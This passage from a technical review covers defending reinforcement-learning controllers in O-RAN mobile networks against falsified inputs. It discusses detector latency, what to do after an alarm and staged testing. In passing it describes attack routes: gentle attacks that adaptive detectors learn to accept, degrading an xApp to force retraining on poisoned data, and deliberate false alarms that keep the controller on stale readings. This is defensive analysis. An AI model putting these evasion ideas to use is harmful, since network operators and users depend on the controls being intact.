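Adaptation also creates a security problem. Martinez Gil and colleagues report that their method flags the start of an anomaly, then quickly adapts and stops raising alarms, which they present as an advantage because it spares the operator repeated alarms. But the detector would also come to treat a persistent attack as normal, and it might never flag one that starts gently. A defender could reduce this risk by keeping a second, fixed threshold and requiring approval for large adjustments.

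According to *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026), a drop in a model's performance can automatically trigger retraining under the framework of 3GPP, a mobile network standards body. In O-RAN, the slower controller monitors the xApps and decides when they need retraining. An attacker who lowers an xApp's performance could therefore trigger retraining on data that contains the attack.

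A drift detector cannot easily prevent this, because drift and attacks both change the distribution of the data. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) uses the difference between normal and faulty radio links as an example of drift. An operator would need other evidence to tell drift from an attack, such as a record of software releases and public events, or measurements from equipment the attacker can't reach.

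### Computing time and alarm delay

A detector can stop a false observation only if it finishes within the xApp's control loop, which takes 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Some detectors are easily fast enough. ORAN-DEFEND uses a 160 × 20 matrix to compress each observation from 160 numbers to 20 and expand it back to 160, which takes 6,400 multiplications. In the traffic-steering software that Aizikovich and colleagues used, an isolation forest already checks for users with poor service every 10 milliseconds.

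Larger models may be too slow for the fastest control loops. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, timed agents that defend a simulated computer network. A single policy took 0.27 milliseconds per decision, a group of seven took 6.7 and a group of 37 took 27.8. A detector that measures disagreement between dozens of models could also be too slow.

For detectors that observe behaviour over time, the wait for enough evidence is usually much longer than the computation. The table converts delays from games and simulators into time on a network, assuming the detector would need the same number of steps there:

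| Detector | Steps | At 10 ms per step | At 100 ms | At 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature test | 1 | Before the agent acts | Before the agent acts | Before the agent acts |
| World model that predicts 16 steps ahead | 16 | 0.16 s | 1.6 s | 16 s |
| Time-series features, average in LunarLander | 49 | 0.5 s | 5 s | 49 s |
| PEDM, average in LunarLander | 272 | 2.7 s | 27 s | 4.5 min |
| Action pairs (AD³), Pong settings | 600 | 6 s | 1 min | 10 min |

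The interval between KPI reports also limits how quickly a detector can flag an attack. If reports arrive once a second, a detector that needs ten of them has to wait ten seconds, even if the controller makes decisions more often.

### What to do after an alarm

In the Pong experiments of Tekgul and colleagues, an alarm suspended the task. A mobile network has to keep running, so after an alarm its controller needs another basis for its decisions. None of the network studies compares the main options under the same attack.

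After an alarm, the network could switch to a simpler fallback controller. We can roughly estimate when this is worthwhile from the traffic-steering results of Balakrishnan and colleagues. Their agent achieved a coverage rate of about 0.31 gigabits per second without an attack and 0.16 when they altered its inputs directly, while the simple rule of connecting each phone to the strongest signal achieved 0.20. Switching to the rule therefore gains 0.04 if the alarm is real and loses 0.11 if it is false. If p is the share of alarms that are real, switching helps on average only if 0.04p > 0.11(1 − p), or p > 73%. In the earlier example, fewer than 1% of alarms were real, so switching at every alarm would do more harm than good. The calculation also assumes that the attack doesn't affect the fallback, but the rule relies on phones' signal reports, which an attacker may have altered too.

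The controller could also reuse the last trusted reading. This takes little computation and works well if false readings are rare and the detector catches the first one. But the reading soon becomes outdated, since a phone in a car on a motorway moves about 30 metres a second. If the alarm comes late, the last "trusted" reading may also be false. An attacker could also trigger alarms deliberately to keep the controller using old readings.

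The controller could also act on a restored observation, which limits the damage from false alarms. Restoration with an autoencoder worked well on ORAN-DEFEND's recorded KPIs, but it can make unusual observations look normal. If a mast fails or a large crowd gathers, the true KPIs will be unusual, and the controller needs those values.

A human operator can use information that the detector lacks, but can't respond within a second. At five minutes per alarm, checking 8,640 alarms a day would keep 30 people busy around the clock. Operators are more useful for investigating repeated alarms, inspecting the suspect link and deciding whether to take the agent out of service. People may also have to decide which responses a program can carry out by itself. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2024) notes that it is unclear which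 automated actions security teams' policies would permit.

These options work best together. The agent could use restored observations after a first alarm and switch to the fallback only if alarms continue. By then, an operator would have had a chance to look for the cause.

### Testing in stages

Developers can find many of these problems before a detector influences a live network. The easiest test is to replay recorded telemetry. A few months of KPIs from real cells would show how the false positive rate changes between day and night and after software releases. Researchers can also add false reports to the recordings to measure detection. However, recorded KPIs don't change with the agent's actions. If a false report makes the agent move users to the wrong cell, the later KPIs won't show the resulting congestion, so replay can't measure most of the damage from an attack or the benefit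 of responding to it.

A digital twin, a virtual copy of a particular network, can respond to the agent's decisions. In *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning Training over Digital Twin Enabled Multi-fidelity Networks*, Yu, Farooq and colleagues (2026) used one to train an agent that tilts a base station's antennas. Data from the twin were easier to collect than data from the physical network but less accurate, so a second agent learned how much of each to use. The researchers, some of them at Ericsson, ran these experiments in simulation. Because of the twin's errors, a detector threshold set on it may be wrong for the real network.

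Aizikovich and colleagues' setup is closer to a live network because it connects simulated phones and cells to real O-RAN controller software. Emulation, which runs real software on virtual machines, is more realistic than simulation but slower. Wolk and colleagues cite a study in which one episode on a small emulated computer network took 20 to 30 minutes. At that speed, a million training episodes run one after another would take at least 38 years, but a test of 1,000 episodes would take two to three weeks.

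A realistic simulator also needs realistic detection rates. Oesch and colleagues trained agents to defend a simulated computer network and found that the agents' performance depended on how often they could see the attacker's actions. By default, they saw every action. The researchers considered detection rates of 50% for newly added users and 5% for new sessions more realistic. Similarly, a network controller that relies on an attack detector needs testing with the detector's real misses and false alarms.

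The next stage is silent operation, in which the detector reads live KPIs and logs its alarms without affecting the controller. This measures the false positive rate, computing time and drift under real conditions. To measure detection as well, researchers could add false reports to a copy of the data that only the detector receives. No published study appears to have done this with an attack detector for a reinforcement learning controller. Silent operation should last long enough to include busy periods and at least one software release. It would take about 18 months without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that a detector averages no more than one every six months.

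A limited live trial is needed to show how well the network copes when the detector intervenes, because a detector running silently never does. CASTLE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, planned such a trial for agents that defend computer networks. Oesch and colleagues write that the agents would be tested first in simulation, then in emulation and finally on part of an existing network. They warn that an agent that passes all three stages may still be hard to retrain for another organization's network.
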